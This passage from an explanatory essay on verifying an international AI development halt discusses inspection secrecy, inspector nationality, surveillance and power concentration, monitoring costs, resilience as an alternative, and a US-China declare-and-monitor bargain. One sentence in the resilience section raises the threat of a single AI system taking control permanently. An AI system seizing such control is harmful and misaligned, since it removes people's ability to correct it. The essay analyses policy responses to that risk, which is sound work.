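Both sides also need to believe that the equipment does only what its designers intended. The gateway in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* contains no processor that both sides must trust. The two sides generate its random numbers together through a coin-flip protocol, so neither can choose the result. The mutually verified data centre would protect records during a re-run in a broadly similar way. These designs protect the data, but they can't control what people notice while installing the equipment.

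A state can also move its secrets away from the sites being inspected. START I, the American-Soviet nuclear treaty of 1991, made monitoring easier by keeping long-range missiles away from space-launch sites. The MIRI draft similarly asks states to avoid housing AI chips with unrelated computers, and Harack and colleagues recommend keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible. An intelligence agency that uses AI chips to sift intercepted messages can't separate the two, because its secrets are on the chips.

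Article VII of the MIRI draft allows lighter access to such places. They might have more automated monitoring, less physical access for foreign inspectors and stricter security during visits. Scher and colleagues would still require proof that the site was doing nothing forbidden, and they admit that other states might resent the difference in treatment. A bigger problem is that a government planning to cheat would pick the building with the lightest access. On the earlier assumptions, 10,000 H100s in a military data centre could reach the draft's limit for new models in 28 hours. Automated monitoring would have to be better there than anywhere else, and much of it doesn't exist yet.

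### Whose inspectors

Under the INF and START treaties, the United States and the Soviet Union checked each other's compliance without an international agency. The MIRI draft keeps this arrangement, with its technical body as coordinator. Neither government would have to rely on an agency it didn't control, but each would have to admit inspectors who worked for its main rival. Coe and Vaynman note that inspectors may include spies, who can recruit sources or identify targets. The draft offers some protection in challenge inspections, where the inspected state must approve the team's members.

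A single agency like the IAEA looks safer because its staff have a duty of confidentiality and face criminal penalties for leaks. A country may still distrust international inspectors, though. Iraq was inspected by a United Nations commission and feared that the findings would help the United States.

The MIRI draft's technical body would protect confidential information less well than the IAEA does, because it would have to give the United States and China everything it received, unfiltered. If a Brazilian company showed the body its chip records, both governments would get them.

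### The case against

Even if no secrets leaked, officials would still be monitoring private computing. Baker and colleagues limit their proposals to projects that use thousands of AI chips for months, and note that leaving smaller computing alone reduces the scope for government overreach. The MIRI draft sets its threshold at 16 H100s, and if that had to keep falling as algorithms improved, a desktop computer could eventually need to be registered. Screening people's chatbot queries, which may become necessary as models learn to do AI research, would be even more intrusive.

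Supporters answer that governments already inspect dangerous industries closely. Under the proposal in AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, inspectors would work beside staff in laboratories and data centres, questioning them and examining equipment, as inspectors do at banks and nuclear plants. The article argues that an unapproved training run would then be about as hard to hide as a plane taking off in front of an air-traffic controller. That comparison is reasonable for large runs in known buildings but less helpful for small clusters. The comparison with banks is also limited, because a bank's inspectors normally work for the bank's own government.

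The objection about power is harder to answer. AI is useful in almost every occupation, so whoever decides which models people may train has some influence over all those occupations. Baker and colleagues warn that verification without proper restraint could centralise information and power, and they would require several parties to approve any enforcement. The MIRI draft gives the decisive votes to two governments, which might also be able to switch off other countries' chips.

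If a university in Lyon wanted to train a language model on 16 H100s for ten days, the run would be just over the approval threshold, so an American and a Chinese inspector would both have to agree in writing. The draft gives French inspectors no matching right over a run in California or Shenzhen. Countries that stayed out would lose access to new AI chips, and members could attack their data centres as a last resort if they tried to build superintelligence.

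Scher and colleagues reply that authority should follow power and that the council can admit more members. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also divides states into those that may have nuclear weapons and those that may not, and 191 parties have joined it. But India, Pakistan and Israel stayed out and built nuclear weapons, and North Korea joined and then left.

China has its own complaint about inequality. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that Beijing won't accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States must be ready to threaten trade restrictions to get a mutual deal. A halt that left existing models running would do little to close the current gap between the two countries, so negotiators might have to offer China something else, such as access to better models.

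### What it would cost

Under the MIRI draft, the members of the Executive Council, at first the United States and China, would pay the regular budget and settle the amounts themselves. Shavit estimated 232 inspectors, assuming that chips would log their own activity and that inspectors would visit only a sample. Permanent posts would take many more people. If the world's covered clusters ended up in 500 buildings, and each of the two governments kept one inspector in every building around the clock, together they would need about 5,000 people, since each post takes roughly five to staff. At $200,000 a year each, they would cost $1 billion a year.

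The computing might cost more than the inspectors. If monitoring and re-runs used 1% of the world's estimated 20.2 million frontier AI chips, they would tie up hardware worth about $6 billion at the 2025 price of an H100. An overhead of 20%, roughly that of OpenAI's new internal monitoring, would tie up about $126 billion. Operators would pay this cost at first and presumably pass some of it on to customers. Owners would also have to move small clusters. If the US government seized chips or buildings to do this, the Constitution would require it to compensate them.

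Coe and Vaynman leave the price of inspections out of their model because it is usually negligible beside the cost of arming. Even $126 billion is under 5% of world military spending in 2016. But people who would have benefited from better models lose far more from the halt itself than from paying for inspections.

Preparation could be the tighter constraint, because even Harack and colleagues, who are fairly optimistic, expect it to take a few years of intense work.

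### Spending the effort on resilience

Governments could build societal resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it, instead of an inspection system. Scher and colleagues answer the objection that people manage most dangerous technologies by building defences and adapting, and could do the same with AI. Resilience might mean hospitals that can keep working through a cyberattack, or laboratories that can spot a new disease early. A country can do this by itself, without admitting foreign inspectors, and the work would still be useful if a halt collapsed.

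Scher and colleagues support work on resilience but consider it insufficient. They give biological weapons as an example of attacks that may always be cheaper than the defences against them. Even where defenders would eventually win, attackers may get capable AI before anyone has repaired the weak points. The choice between resilience and a halt depends largely on whether society would survive its first serious mistake. Resilience looks like a better investment than a worldwide inspection system if AI causes a series of disasters that people can recover from, but it would not help if a single system could take control permanently.

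### A bargain for warning

Daley examines a much less demanding agreement, in which the United States and China would keep developing AI but would each declare any training run above a set size in advance and let the other monitor it. Only undeclared or unmonitored runs above that size would be illegal. Laboratories and cloud companies would keep tamper-evident records, and a jointly governed secretariat would compare these with chip inventories and ask for access if something didn't match.

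Governments would be less tempted to cheat than under a halt if they could train large models by declaring the runs. That makes G smaller in Coe and Vaynman's formula, so less monitoring would be enough. The verifier would still have to find undeclared runs, so it would need much the same equipment as under a halt.

Daley thinks the bargain could appeal to both sides if neither expected a short lead to become a lasting monopoly, and if the cost of an emergency effort to catch up outweighed the benefits of secrecy. If a large lead could be decisive, the country in front would have little reason to give warning. The bargain also wouldn't stop anyone from building superintelligence. But Scher and colleagues' staged plan begins with limited declarations, chip tracking and research on verification, so supporters of either agreement could begin with similar steps. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and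 China will never trust each other on AI*, proposes a pact in between, with shared warning signs and enforceable brakes that wouldn't depend on trust.

Even limited monitoring could create a cycle of suspicion. Daley expects that a government afraid of spying would restrict the data it shared, leaving its rival in doubt. Opponents of the deal in the rival's capital would cite that doubt to demand more access, which would increase the fear of spying. Opponents of a nuclear test ban pointed out that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. This was physically possible, but they tended to assume the best conditions for cheating. Politicians have to decide how much doubt they will accept, even when sensors can be used to measure how much remains.

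Daley wants engineers, companies and independent scientists to start testing equipment before governments commit to positions. An international group of experts did this for the nuclear test ban, and it took them two decades. Daley thinks AI would need much shorter rounds of testing, which could begin unofficially.

None of this helps unless both governments are willing to make a deal. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that rivals must be open to an agreement in principle before it is worth working out how to verify one without enabling espionage. That willingness can appear unexpectedly. According to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*, Vaynman's 2026 book finds that domestic upheaval, such as a change of leader or social unrest, can make arms control possible between enemies.
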